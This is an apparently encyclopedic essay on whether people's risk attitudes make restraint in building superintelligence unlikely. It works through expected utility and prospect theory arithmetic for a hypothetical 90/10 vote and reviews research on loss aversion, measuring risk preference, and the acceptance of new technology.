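# Risk Attitudes and the Willingness to Gamble on Transformative Technology: What They Imply for AI Development

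## The argument from people's readiness to gamble

A risk attitude is how strongly a person prefers or avoids uncertain outcomes, given the probabilities and what the outcomes are worth to that person. Economists and psychologists have long measured it in choices about money, health and work. It has more recently entered the debate over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Supporters of building superintelligence expect it to cure most diseases, perhaps including old age, and to create enormous wealth. Some of them also accept that it might kill everyone. Estimates of extinction risk, the probability that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans, range from negligible to near certain.

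Some writers doubt that people will hold back from a bet with that downside. Most of them write on blogs and on LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI risk has long been a staple topic. They think people take risks for large gains all the time and will do so here too. No single writer sets out the full reasoning, so the numbered version below is a reconstruction. It combines points that different people made for different purposes, including some who were attacking the view.

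1. Many people accept serious risks for large gains.
2. That readiness drives the uptake of new technology.
3. Advanced AI offers a gamble of this kind, and taking it can look reasonable by people's own lights.
4. Those willing to take the gamble are in a position to decide for everyone.

The conclusion of this argument is that restraint, meaning a deliberate decision not to build or deploy a technology or to delay doing so, is unlikely from individuals and in politics.

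The argument is a forecast, so a reader can think the gamble monstrous and still find the argument convincing, or think the gamble wise and reject the argument because they expect governments to forbid it. How much each premise matters depends on who can make the decision. If a handful of developers can decide for everyone, their risk attitudes matter a great deal and the public's hardly matter. If voters and legislatures can stop the developers, the argument requires a majority that is ready to gamble, or at least one that doesn't object strongly enough to act.

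### Who argues this way, and who objects

Nicholas Decker (2026) makes the argument most directly in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay that starts from the premise that everyone now alive will die anyway. Decker thinks the only plausible way to avoid this is AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what human minds can do). On this view, extinction would be "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". Decker believes that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since they already risk death every day for lesser pleasures. That last step is weaker than it looks, because accepting the tiny chance of death in a drive to the beach doesn't show that a person would accept a one in ten chance.

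The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a more careful case, which the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) quotes and opposes in *Full speed ahead!*. Bostrom likens building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Häggström finds the policy abhorrent and doubts that ordinary people want it. He predicts that the average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of a thousand years, would reject even 1% and wonder about the sanity of whoever was asking. Decker and Häggström have opposite hunches about what ordinary people would accept, and neither offers a survey.

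Häggström does, however, support part of the argument on the question of who decides. He thinks Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has more influence on the race to superintelligence than almost anyone, and a temperament that might lead him to go ahead without the consent of the rest of humanity. People who oppose the gamble can accept this premise even more firmly than those who support it.

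The LessWrong post *Saying the quiet part out loud* gives the bluntest version of the third premise. Its writer wants to balance caution and recklessness so that AGI arrives at the last moment that still saves the writer and the people close to them. The writer considers this compatible with how most people behave, since they value their own lives and their families' far above those of strangers or descendants. The post suggests that many people may secretly hold this view, though the writer had never met anyone who voiced it and had no idea how plausible that was. One commenter thought most decent people would give up their own lives to save their civilisation from extinction. Another argued that if AGI is close, a selfish person gains more by making it safer than by speeding it up.

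This writer's view is awkward for the argument, because the writer accepts the gamble but expects restraint to win. In the post, written just after Britain's 2023 AI summit, the writer worried that the movement for a pause was gaining too much momentum, because governments are good at delaying things and bad at speeding them up.

There are other reasons for pessimism about regulation. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who thought that an attempt to slow AGI research by regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technology, which creates jobs and cures diseases. This supports the conclusion but not the premise about uptake, since even a very timid public would welcome these benefits if it believed the technology was safe. Grace replies that people slow down valuable technologies fairly often out of caution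 or ethics, and her examples include human cloning and decades of delayed vaccine research. But she also concedes that the gamble is attractive to people alive today, who could die just short of utopia if it came a little later, although the delay would be fine for posterity.

### A vote at 90 to 10

As a simple case, suppose the whole world votes on whether to build superintelligence. If the vote is yes, there is a 90% chance of utopia, in which people are rich, healthy and live as long as they like, and a 10% chance of extinction. If the vote is no, life stays as it is.

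The standard tool for such choices is expected utility: the value of each outcome to a person, multiplied by its probability and summed. Utility has no natural unit, so one can fix two points on the scale freely. Let extinction be worth 0 and the present 1, and call the value of utopia U. Then

expected utility of yes = 0.9 × U + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9U

expected utility of no = 1

An expected-utility maximiser, someone who always picks the option with the higher total, votes yes if 0.9U is greater than 1, so U must be greater than about 1.11. This is a low threshold for a utopia, since the step up from the present to utopia only has to be a little more than one ninth as large as the step down from the present to extinction.

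The same arithmetic gives each voter's acceptable risk, which is the highest probability of catastrophe at which the voter would still take a given gamble. For this gamble, it equals 1 − 1/U.

| Value of utopia (present = 1) | Acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1% |
| 1.11 | 10% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

People seem to fall throughout this table. Adam Kaufman, in a comment on a LessWrong post by Grace (2025), *Winning the power to lose*, observed that some would happily take a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of a superintelligence that does what humans want, while others would refuse a 10% chance of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia. On the scale above, the first group values utopia at 2 or more and the second values it below 1.11. Both choices can be rational under expected utility theory.

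Häggström's ordinary person, who turns down even a 1% risk, would have to value a thousand-year life at less than 1.01 times an ordinary one. It is hard to believe that people expect a thousand years to be so little better. Some may not believe in the utopia. Others may be thinking of their children, or may object to anyone making this bet on behalf of the species, an objection that a formula based on one person's U has no obvious way to include.

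Risk aversion also makes a no more likely. It means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average payoff, and expected utility theory represents it by how quickly extra amounts of a good thing lose their value. Take a voter with 40 years left to live, for whom utopia means 1,000 years. If every year counts equally, U is 25 and the acceptable risk is 96%. If value grows only with the square root of the years, U falls to 5 and the acceptable risk to 80%. If extra years add almost nothing after the first century or so, U can drop below 1.11, and this voter says no. Economists who study the trade-off replace the invented U with an explicit function of income or lifespan, and their answers also depend on how quickly extra income or years lose value.

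Some people hesitate to gamble even when they agree that the expected value is positive. In *Mourning a life without AI*, the writer imagines a button with a 60% chance of death and a 15% chance of billions of years in utopia, and would be very scared to press it despite considering its expected value extremely positive. If the other 25% leaves life unchanged, pressing has the higher expected value when utopia is worth more than five times the present. The fear may mean that the writer values those billions of years less than the post suggests. It may also mean that expected utility poorly describes how people choose, as psychologists who favour prospect theory have long held. In that theory, losses weigh more than equal gains.

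### How large the risk is, and how much of it one would accept

Risk perception is how likely or how serious a person believes a danger to be. People often confuse it with acceptable risk, which is separate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, once gave a "Faust parameter" of perhaps 0.02, meaning the chance of existential catastrophe that Aaronson would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Readers took this for an estimate of the danger, and one asked why it was so low. Aaronson (2023) explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that the number described a willingness to accept risk, not a forecast. Aaronson then gave a forecast, also around 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction.

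What could change a person's vote depends on both how large they think the risk is and how much risk they would accept. One person votes yes because they think the risk is 1% and would accept 5%. Another votes yes because they think it is 10% and would accept 50%. Evidence that the true figure is 20% would change only the first person's vote.

People disagree about which kind of voter the enthusiasts are. Kaufman argued that some of them know the danger and want to go ahead regardless. Knight Lee, another commenter under Grace's post, answered that people who are enthusiastic about speed tend to think the risk is low, and that even those who admit a danger mostly disagree with their critics about facts, such as how bad the future would be if a rival country got there first. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, disagreed, saying that in his experience many of these disputes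 come down to values, such as how bad it is if ageing parents miss a cure because of a delay. None of them had data. If Lee is right, the argument from readiness to gamble is much weaker, because developers would be pressing on out of optimism, and good evidence of danger might stop them.

The vote also differs from real decisions about advanced AI in that everyone knows the odds. Economists call a gamble with unknown odds ambiguous. Given a choice between an urn with 90 white balls and 10 black ones and an urn with 100 balls in an undisclosed mix, many people avoid the second, even when their best guess is that both have the same contents. The odds for advanced AI are similarly unknown. Consider a voter with a U of 2, who would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. If their best guess for the risk is 10% but they think it could be anything from 1% to 60%, they would vote yes based on their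 best guess but no based on the worst figure they find plausible. So someone who opposes building superintelligence in the real world might still vote for it if the odds were guaranteed to be 90 to 10.

### What the calculation leaves open

The formula does not specify whose utility to use. *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, another forum post, compares switching on AGI today at a 50% extinction risk with waiting 70 years for a risk of 1%. A 55-year-old will not live to see the later date, so for them waiting is worth about 1 and switching on AGI today is worth 0.5U, where U is the value of utopia. Going ahead today is therefore better for them if U is above 2. Future generations get utopia either way if nothing goes wrong, so they compare 0.5U with 0.99U, and waiting is better for them however large U is. Barnett argues in the comments on Grace's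 post that unborn people are merely potential, since their existence depends on present choices, which makes their moral standing much less clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, distinguish in *Are you anti-technology?* between gambling one's own life, gambling the lives of customers or bystanders, and gambling the species. The imaginary vote would at least give people a chance to consent, but no developer has held a real one.

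The vote also doesn't allow for waiting. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They think it would be a tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds, but they want humanity to take the time to build them safely while ordinary medicine, narrow AI tools and brain preservation help the people who are dying now. Still, people would die during a delay. Logan Riggs, also commenting under Grace's post, put these deaths at roughly 1% of the world's population per year, so if only living people count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts extinction risk by more than one percentage point.

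That figure also lets us assess a third option, which is to wait. Suppose a ten-year wait would reduce the risk from 10% to 1%. An average person would have about a 90% chance of surviving the decade and then a 99% chance of utopia, or 89.5% overall, against 90% for going ahead now. The two options are almost tied, and the young should prefer to wait. A two-year wait that halved the risk would be better than either, at about 93%. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, reasons similarly and would accept a year's delay for a ten-point cut in extinction risk, but not a decade's delay for a single point. Barnett's support for speed therefore depends heavily on the factual belief that delay would hardly make AI safer.

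Finally, the 10% figure is an estimate, and people's estimates differ. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%. Barnett thinks the chance of AI directly causing extinction is very low. Yudkowsky and Soares think rushing ahead means that everyone dies. At odds like theirs, risk attitudes make little difference, because almost nobody's U is large enough to justify the gamble. Grace compares that situation to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because almost nobody stands to gain from it, though someone would still have to deal with irrational people and people with unusual values.

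## How psychologists and economists measure risk-taking, and what they find

The first premise of the argument is that many people accept serious risks for large gains. Expected utility theory is compatible with any degree of boldness or caution, so researchers have to test this premise by observing people's choices or asking about them. They have done this for decades, mostly with small bets on money.

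The best-known theory to come out of this work is prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) proposed that people value gains and losses rather than their total wealth, and that they do not weight outcomes simply by their probability. Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) quantified both ideas with formulas that most studies of loss aversion still use.

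### Prospect theory step by step

The theory assumes that people count outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present state. Someone with $10,000 who wins $100 thinks of this as a gain of $100, not as a new total of $10,100.

A value function then turns each gain or loss x into a value:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 means that each additional dollar matters slightly less than the one before, so a gain of $200 is worth about 1.84 times as much as a gain of $100. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

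The last step is probability weighting. People don't multiply the value of an outcome by its probability p, but by a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.13, and a 95% chance gets only 0.79, because people react most strongly to changes in probability near impossibility or certainty. Raising the chance of a prize from 90% to 100% impresses them more than raising it from 30% to 40%. The value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its weight.

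These estimates come from just 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed them a gamble next to a series of sure amounts, and they said whether they preferred the gamble or each sure amount. The point where a student switched from one to the other gave that student's cash price for the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formulas to each student separately and reported the medians.

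### The fourfold pattern

The formulas also predict these cash prices. For a chance p of winning $100, the price is the sure amount c for which v(c) = w(p) × v(100), so c = 100 × w(p)^(1/0.88). The same calculation works for losses, because the 2.25 appears on both sides and cancels.

| Gamble | Average payoff | Price from the formulas | Students' median price | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 | Seek risk |
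| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 | Avoid risk |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | Avoid risk |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 | Seek risk |

Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. People seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. The curve of the value function alone would make people avoid risk for all gains and seek it for all losses. Probability weighting strengthens both tendencies when the outcome is likely and reverses them when it is unlikely, which is how the same person can buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed the whole pattern.

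This casts some doubt on the first premise. Lotteries are the obvious example of people's love of a large prize, but both the stake and the chance of winning are tiny. The 90/10 vote has a likely gain and an unlikely loss, and people tend to be cautious about both.

The findings behind prospect theory have held up well. In 2020 an international team put 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 article to 4,098 people in 19 countries, using current local currencies. The article had compared pairs of questions to demonstrate 13 departures from expected utility theory, and 12 of them reappeared. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices in these pairs, and expected utility theory for about 44%. Most effects were smaller than in 1979, though. The reflection effect, in which people who are cautious about gains gamble when the same amounts are losses, was much less reliable than the others.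 It appeared in 73% of the tests across questions and countries.

### The 90/10 vote again

Suppose a voter takes the present as the reference point. Utopia is then a gain of size G with a 90% chance, and extinction is a loss of size L with a 10% chance. The decision weights are 0.71 for the gain and 0.17 for the loss, so the voter says yes if

0.71 × G^0.88 > 2.25 × 0.17 × L^0.88

which means that G must be more than about 0.49 times L. Someone who went by expected value would ask for only 0.11 times L. Loss aversion and probability weighting contribute about equally to the difference. With the value function alone and plain probabilities, the required gain would be 0.21 times the loss, and with the weights but no loss aversion it would be 0.20.

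On the scale where extinction is worth 0 and the present is worth 1, the loss is 1 and the gain is U − 1. The voter therefore says yes when utopia is worth more than about 1.49, instead of 1.11. Under prospect theory, the typical voter is much more cautious but still accepts a 10% risk of extinction if they think utopia would be about 50% better than the present. Ordinary loss aversion can't explain why someone who really believed in a thousand years of good life would turn down the gamble.

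Prospect theory doesn't do much better with Häggström's ordinary person, who rejects even a 1% risk. Its formulas give a threshold of 1.07, compared with 1.01 under expected utility, and a thousand-year life should easily exceed both. But the weighting formula fits the data well only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. The theory therefore can't predict whether a voter will be horrified by a 1% risk of extinction or disregard it.

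The choice of reference point may matter more than any of these numbers. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery for a fatal condition and Decker's reminder that everyone alive will die anyway both encourage people to see the present as a loss. A voter who has come to regard a long life in utopia as normal would see an ordinary lifespan as a sure loss of U − 1 and extinction as a larger loss of U. Building superintelligence offers this voter a chance to lose nothing. Since every outcome is now a loss or zero, loss aversion no longer counts against the gamble. The table gives the value of utopia above which each voter accepts it.

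| Extinction risk | Expected utility | Prospect theory, present as reference point | Prospect theory, utopia as reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.49 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 13.7 | 4.0 |

At a 50% risk, a voter who thinks utopia is worth 3 refuses the gamble when comparing the outcomes with the present, but accepts it when comparing them with utopia. At high risks, using utopia as the reference point makes people accept more risk than expected utility theory implies. Something similar could happen to leaders who fear falling behind a rival, if they see standing still as a loss. This argument is tentative because it relies on people gambling to escape losses, which was the weakest result in the 2020 replication. It is also unclear how many people could be persuaded to see a normal lifespan as a loss, since most are used to the idea of having one.

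### From dollars to lives

None of the gambles behind these estimates involved more than $400. Tversky and Kahneman confined their model to money, and they paid the students a flat fee regardless of their choices. They limited their claim about small probabilities to outcomes that are not extreme, which excludes extinction.

Larger sums do not seem to make the distortions go away. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in which Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata let students in Beijing earn about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. Even at the highest stakes, the students priced a 5% chance of winning at about three times its average payoff. But they showed little of the usual caution about likely gains, which Tversky and Kahneman attribute to the method, since people tend to name higher prices when asked to sell a gamble. The students also could only win money.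 Experimenters can't reasonably take three months' income from participants, so high-stakes evidence about losses is much harder to get.

Applying the formulas to lives requires assuming that multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies the price of the gamble by ten. This was roughly true of the students' choices between $50 and $400, but it may fail when people could lose everything they have. Someone who loses money can earn it back and is alive to regret the bet, while someone who dies can do neither. Some people may also refuse to stake their survival for any prize, and no finite loss-aversion factor can represent that attitude.

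This last attitude can't be universal, since people accept small risks of death for convenience and some patients choose dangerous treatments. But those people are risking their own lives, while the vote also risks everyone else's, and people may choose differently for others. The 0.49 therefore suggests that people are ordinarily much more cautious than maximizing expected value would require, but it isn't an estimate of how they would vote.

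### How common is loss aversion?

Even for money, researchers disagree about the loss-aversion estimate of 2.25. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. The blog post *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (Healthcare Economist, 2024) lists two reviews with lower figures. One found 1.31 across 17 studies of financial lotteries, and the other found between 1.49 and 1.73 across 33 studies of how consumers choose brands.

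If the other estimates stay the same, a factor of 1.955 lowers the gain required in the 90/10 vote from 0.49 to 0.42 times the loss, and a factor of 1.31 lowers it to 0.27. The original figure also seems too high for the students it came from. They required a possible win of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100, while the fitted formulas predict that they would require about $274.

An average can also hide the fact that many people are not loss averse at all. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 3,000 people in representative samples of the US population, with real money at stake. They offered one sample of 1,000 people a coin flip that won $10 on one side and lost $12 on the other. The bet loses $1 on average, but 60% of the sample took it, compared with 28% of a group of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists asked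 to predict the results were nearly right about the students but expected only 30% of the general public to accept.

The researchers then estimated each person's loss aversion with questions that adapted to their earlier answers. Depending on the sample, between 47% and 57% of Americans were loss tolerant, meaning that they gave losses less weight than equal gains. Among the students, it was between 16% and 32%. Many Americans took risks when they could lose money as well as win it, but were cautious when they could only win. Only 39% of them preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90.

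Chapman and colleagues think many earlier studies missed this mainly because they used students, who differ from the public, but also because of the questions they asked. One large survey of the general population offered people 56 lotteries, none with a negative average payoff, so loss-tolerant people had no chance to show their tolerance. Colin Camerer, an economist, worked on both the Chapman study and the 2024 review of 607 estimates, which are the best evidence on each side. The two results are compatible if loss aversion is strong in the groups that researchers usually study and much weaker among everyone else.

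The public's attitude to losses is what matters for the vote. Half of Americans would have a loss-aversion factor below 1, so the gain they require is less than 0.20 times the loss, still assuming ordinary probability weighting. This supports the first premise more than any other finding in the psychology of risk. But the stakes were about $12, and a person who doesn't mind losing $12 may feel quite differently about losing everything. Some evidence suggests that the attitude carries over to larger stakes, since loss-tolerant people had more of their assets in shares, gambled more and had suffered more financial shocks. However, these are correlations, and a financial shock might itself change how someone feels about losses.

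### Lotteries, questionnaires and reported behaviour

Economists prefer to measure risk attitudes with lotteries, because people who choose badly lose real money. Psychologists more often use questionnaires, which ask people how willing they are to take risks in general or in some area such as health or sport. Public health researchers tend to ask about behaviour, such as how many cigarettes people smoke or how often they drink. If each person has one underlying attitude to risk, all three methods should identify roughly the same people as risk-takers.

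Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, tested this on 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each participant spent a day completing 39 measures: 22 from questionnaires, 9 from lotteries and computer games, and 8 from questions about smoking, drug use, gambling and other risky behaviour. In one game, players pump up a balloon on a screen and earn more with each pump, but lose the money if it bursts.

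The researchers then calculated the correlations between the measures. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that one measure does not help predict the other.

| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires with each other | 0.20 |
| Reported behaviour with reported behaviour | 0.18 |
| Questionnaires with reported behaviour | 0.13 |
| Lotteries and games with each other | 0.08 |
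| Lotteries and games with questionnaires | 0.06 |
| Lotteries and games with reported behaviour | 0.03 |

Results from the lotteries and games agreed with almost none of the other measures, or with each other. When Frey and colleagues ranked the participants from boldest to most cautious on each task and averaged the ranks, the result looked almost the same as if they had ranked people at random. Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist on the team, concluded in a press release carried by the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft that the tasks clearly do not assess risk preference across situations.

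The gap remained after the researchers corrected for random noise, such as a person answering the same lottery differently on two days. They also considered whether the usual payoffs are too small for people to care about. That may explain part of the gap, but questionnaires pay nothing and still agree with each other better than the tasks do. The explanation that best fits prospect theory is that people often work out what they want on the spot, so the wording and layout of each task affect their answers. Choosing between two described lotteries and pumping up a balloon may require different things of people.

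*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger review, confirmed that the methods disagree. It combined 358 measures from long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents and found correlations of around 0.1 or lower between the three methods. Noise is a less likely explanation for the disagreement, since differences in the measures' reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed.

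It is hard to predict a vote on superintelligence from the formulas of prospect theory, because they describe choices between lotteries, and those choices are a poor guide to the risks a person takes elsewhere. Loss aversion may be an exception, given its links with gambling and share ownership in the American surveys. Questionnaires are also limited, because people who call themselves bold may be thinking of skiing or starting a business, and are certainly not thinking of extinction. Reported behaviour depends on opportunity as well as attitude, since people without cars, for example, can't drive recklessly.

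### Who is more willing to take risks

The best data on how risk attitudes differ around the world come from the Global Preference Survey, which the polling company Gallup carried out in 2012. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes its results for about 80,000 people in 76 countries with about 90% of the world's population. Interviewers asked people how willing they were, in general, to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. They also offered five hypothetical choices between a sure payment and an even chance of winning a larger sum or nothing. After each answer, they raised or lowered the sure payment to narrow down the amount that the person valued as much as the gamble. Falk and colleagues first tested which questions best predicted choices with real money, then combined the two measures with roughly equal weight.

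Women were less willing to take risks than men in about 95% of the countries, though the difference was not statistically significant in every country. The average difference was small, a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man is more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen woman about 55% of the time.

Age makes a bigger difference. The survey's estimates imply that a 70-year-old scores about 0.6 standard deviations lower than a 20-year-old of the same sex and country with similar confidence in their mathematics. The decline appears in both rich and poor countries. Older people therefore describe themselves as the least willing to take risks, although they have the most to gain from hurrying AI development. We can't tell from the survey whether their caution or their potential gain would matter more in a choice about AI.

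The ten most risk-tolerant countries are all in Africa or the Middle East, most of them south of the Sahara. Western Europe, Eastern Europe and most of Asia are somewhat below the world average, while the United States, Canada and Australia together are somewhat above it. But only 9% of the variation in risk attitudes is between countries, and the rest is between people in the same country. Noise in the answers makes the share between countries look smaller than it is, but Falk and colleagues are confident that the true share is at most half. A randomly chosen American could easily be more cautious than a randomly chosen German, so national averages are weak evidence that one country will gamble on AI where another will not.

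In almost every country, people who rated themselves good at mathematics were also more willing to take risks. But the link between ability and risk-taking depends on how risk-taking is measured. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig, 2023) found a small positive link between cognitive abilities and risk tolerance in questionnaires, but on average none in lotteries and similar tasks. In the American surveys, people with high cognitive ability took more risks when they could only win and were more loss averse when they could lose. These results do not support describing clever people as either bold or timid in general.

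The worst outcome in the survey's lotteries was winning nothing, so they measure how people feel about giving up a sure gain. That is only part of what people must weigh in the 90/10 vote.

### How far there is a general taste for gambling

Among the students Tversky and Kahneman studied, those who were more cautious than others about gains tended to be bolder about losses. The two psychologists concluded that their data showed no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking, but all of the data came from lotteries.

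Frey and colleagues did find a general factor when they analysed all 39 of their measures together, much as psychologists look for general intelligence behind scores on different mental tests. It accounted for about 19% of all the variation between people. It showed up in the questionnaires and in reported behaviour such as smoking, but hardly at all in the lotteries and games. Further factors covered particular areas, including health, money, sport, driving and work, so someone can be a reckless driver and a careful investor.

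The general factor was also stable. When 109 of the participants repeated the tests six months later, their scores on it had a correlation of 0.85 with their earlier ones, compared with an average of 0.46 for the individual lotteries and games. The 2025 review found the same ordering over longer periods. It estimated that real differences between people, rather than random error, accounted for 61% of the variation in questionnaire answers, 60% in reported behaviour and only 25% in lotteries and games. Questionnaire answers are more stable in middle age than among the young or the old, and somewhat less stable overall than major personality traits. A voter's answer to a single lottery question would therefore be a poor guide even to the same voter's answer a year later.

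The first premise is true if it means that many people take serious risks in some part of their lives. Smokers and self-employed people are common, and the Global Preference Survey found that people who called themselves willing to take risks were more likely to be either. But the argument from readiness to gamble needs more than this, because it uses the risks people already take to predict whether they would accept one that nobody has faced. A general willingness to take risks would support that prediction if it were strong, but it explains less than a fifth of the variation between people on the measures researchers have tried, and none of those measures had people actually risk death for a much longer life. The trait also only ranks people, so we could know that someone is in the boldest tenth of a population without knowing whether they would accept a 50% risk of extinction or refuse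 a 1% risk.

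## Risk attitudes and the uptake of new technology

According to the second premise, people's readiness to take risks drives the uptake of new technology. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, made an early attempt to measure that readiness in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr assumed that a society comes to accept, by trial and error, risks that are roughly worth their benefits, so accident records should show how much risk people accept for a given benefit. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

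### Starr's thousandfold difference

Starr estimated the risk of death from various activities and put a dollar value on their benefits. Some were voluntary, such as hunting and skiing, and others, such as using electric power, were involuntary because people can hardly avoid them. The voluntary activities were about 1,000 times as dangerous as involuntary ones with similar benefits, and Starr concluded that the public accepts roughly that much more risk when it is voluntary. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the danger for twice the benefit.

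If the first result carried over to AI, it would seriously weaken the argument from readiness to gamble. Someone who would accept a 10% risk of death in a gamble they chose would accept only 0.01% in one that others forced on them, and almost nobody outside the AI companies can choose whether anyone builds superintelligence.

But Starr's numbers are fragile. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, redid the calculations with the same data. The cube rule rested partly on evidence that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. But miners would earn something even in a safe job, and once Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for this, risk rose in proportion to the extra pay. They also fitted new curves to the other activities. The table shows how much more risk people accept for twice the benefit.

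| Data | Starr | Otway and Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| Miners' wages | 8 times | 2 times |
| Voluntary activities | 8 times | 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities | 8 times | About 64 times |

The last figure rests on only three points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. Starr had a fourth point for natural hazards, but these have no benefit, so its position on the graph was arbitrary. The new curves for voluntary and involuntary activities cross, so the ratio between them depends on the size of the benefit, and Otway and Cohen considered any single ratio speculative. Estimating the benefits also involved a lot of guesswork. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American by estimating how much national income would fall without it, but a value based on the utility industry's output would be $100 at most.

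People also probably don't accept every danger they live with. Those who breathe the smoke from a power station may not know how harmful it is, or may know and be unable to stop it. Accident records don't show what people believed, and other things change along with the risk. Starr noted that Americans travelled more by car as driving became safer. But Otway and Cohen pointed out that real incomes grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so many people may simply have become able to afford a car. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a danger matter to people. Starr's data make this plausible but can't show how much they matter.

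### Dread and unfamiliarity

Asking people what they think of each risk avoids some of these problems. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the survey online with 75 Americans.

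One group judged the benefits to society and another the risk of death. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. They could also say that it could be riskier. Dividing the perceived risk by this factor gives an acceptable level of risk. These are some of the average scores from the repeat survey:

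| Item | Perceived benefit | Perceived risk | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinations | 70 | 20 | 12 |
| Motor vehicles | 60 | 50 | 6 |
| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 | 26 |
| Handguns | 26 | 77 | 68 |
| Smoking | 13 | 56 | 59 |

If people trade risk against benefit, they should accept more risk from more beneficial technologies. In the 1978 survey, acceptable risk rose only weakly with benefit, with correlations of 0.42 among those who had judged risks and 0.31 among those who had judged benefits. The repeat survey found no significant link. People wanted cars to be almost eight times safer but were content with the present risks of smoking. The wording may explain some of this, since the instructions described an unacceptable risk as one that calls for serious action such as legislation. A person can think smoking is foolish and still oppose legal restrictions on it. The surveys had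 only about 75 people each, which makes it hard to draw further conclusions.

Participants also rated each item on nine scales, such as how voluntary the risk is, how well science understands it and whether it kills many people at once. The ratings were so strongly correlated that two factors accounted for 84% of the variation in the repeat survey. One is dread, which is high for dangers that seem catastrophic, fatal and beyond a person's control. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high when a danger is new, its effects are delayed and the people exposed to it know little about it. In 1978, voluntariness contributed almost entirely to the unfamiliarity factor, but in the repeat survey it contributed equally to both.

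The more people dreaded a technology, the riskier they thought it was. In the repeat survey, people rated unfamiliar technologies as less risky and gave their highest risk scores to well-known causes of death such as handguns. Novelty alone therefore doesn't seem to make people think a technology is very dangerous. Nuclear power had stood out as both dreaded and unfamiliar in 1978, but by the repeat survey it ranked only tenth for unfamiliarity, though people still considered it extremely catastrophic. Neither survey included AI. Unlike a chatbot that helps with homework, an AI that might kill everyone would fit the description of a dreaded risk almost perfectly.

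### Why enthusiasts may not feel they are gambling

Fox-Glassman and Weber describe a simple formula that separates what people believe about a technology from their attitude to risk:

willingness to take the risk = perceived benefit − b × perceived risk

Here b is a person's risk attitude, which is higher for more cautious people. The second premise requires a low b to explain who takes up new technology. But even a very cautious person will take it up if they see little danger in it or a large benefit.

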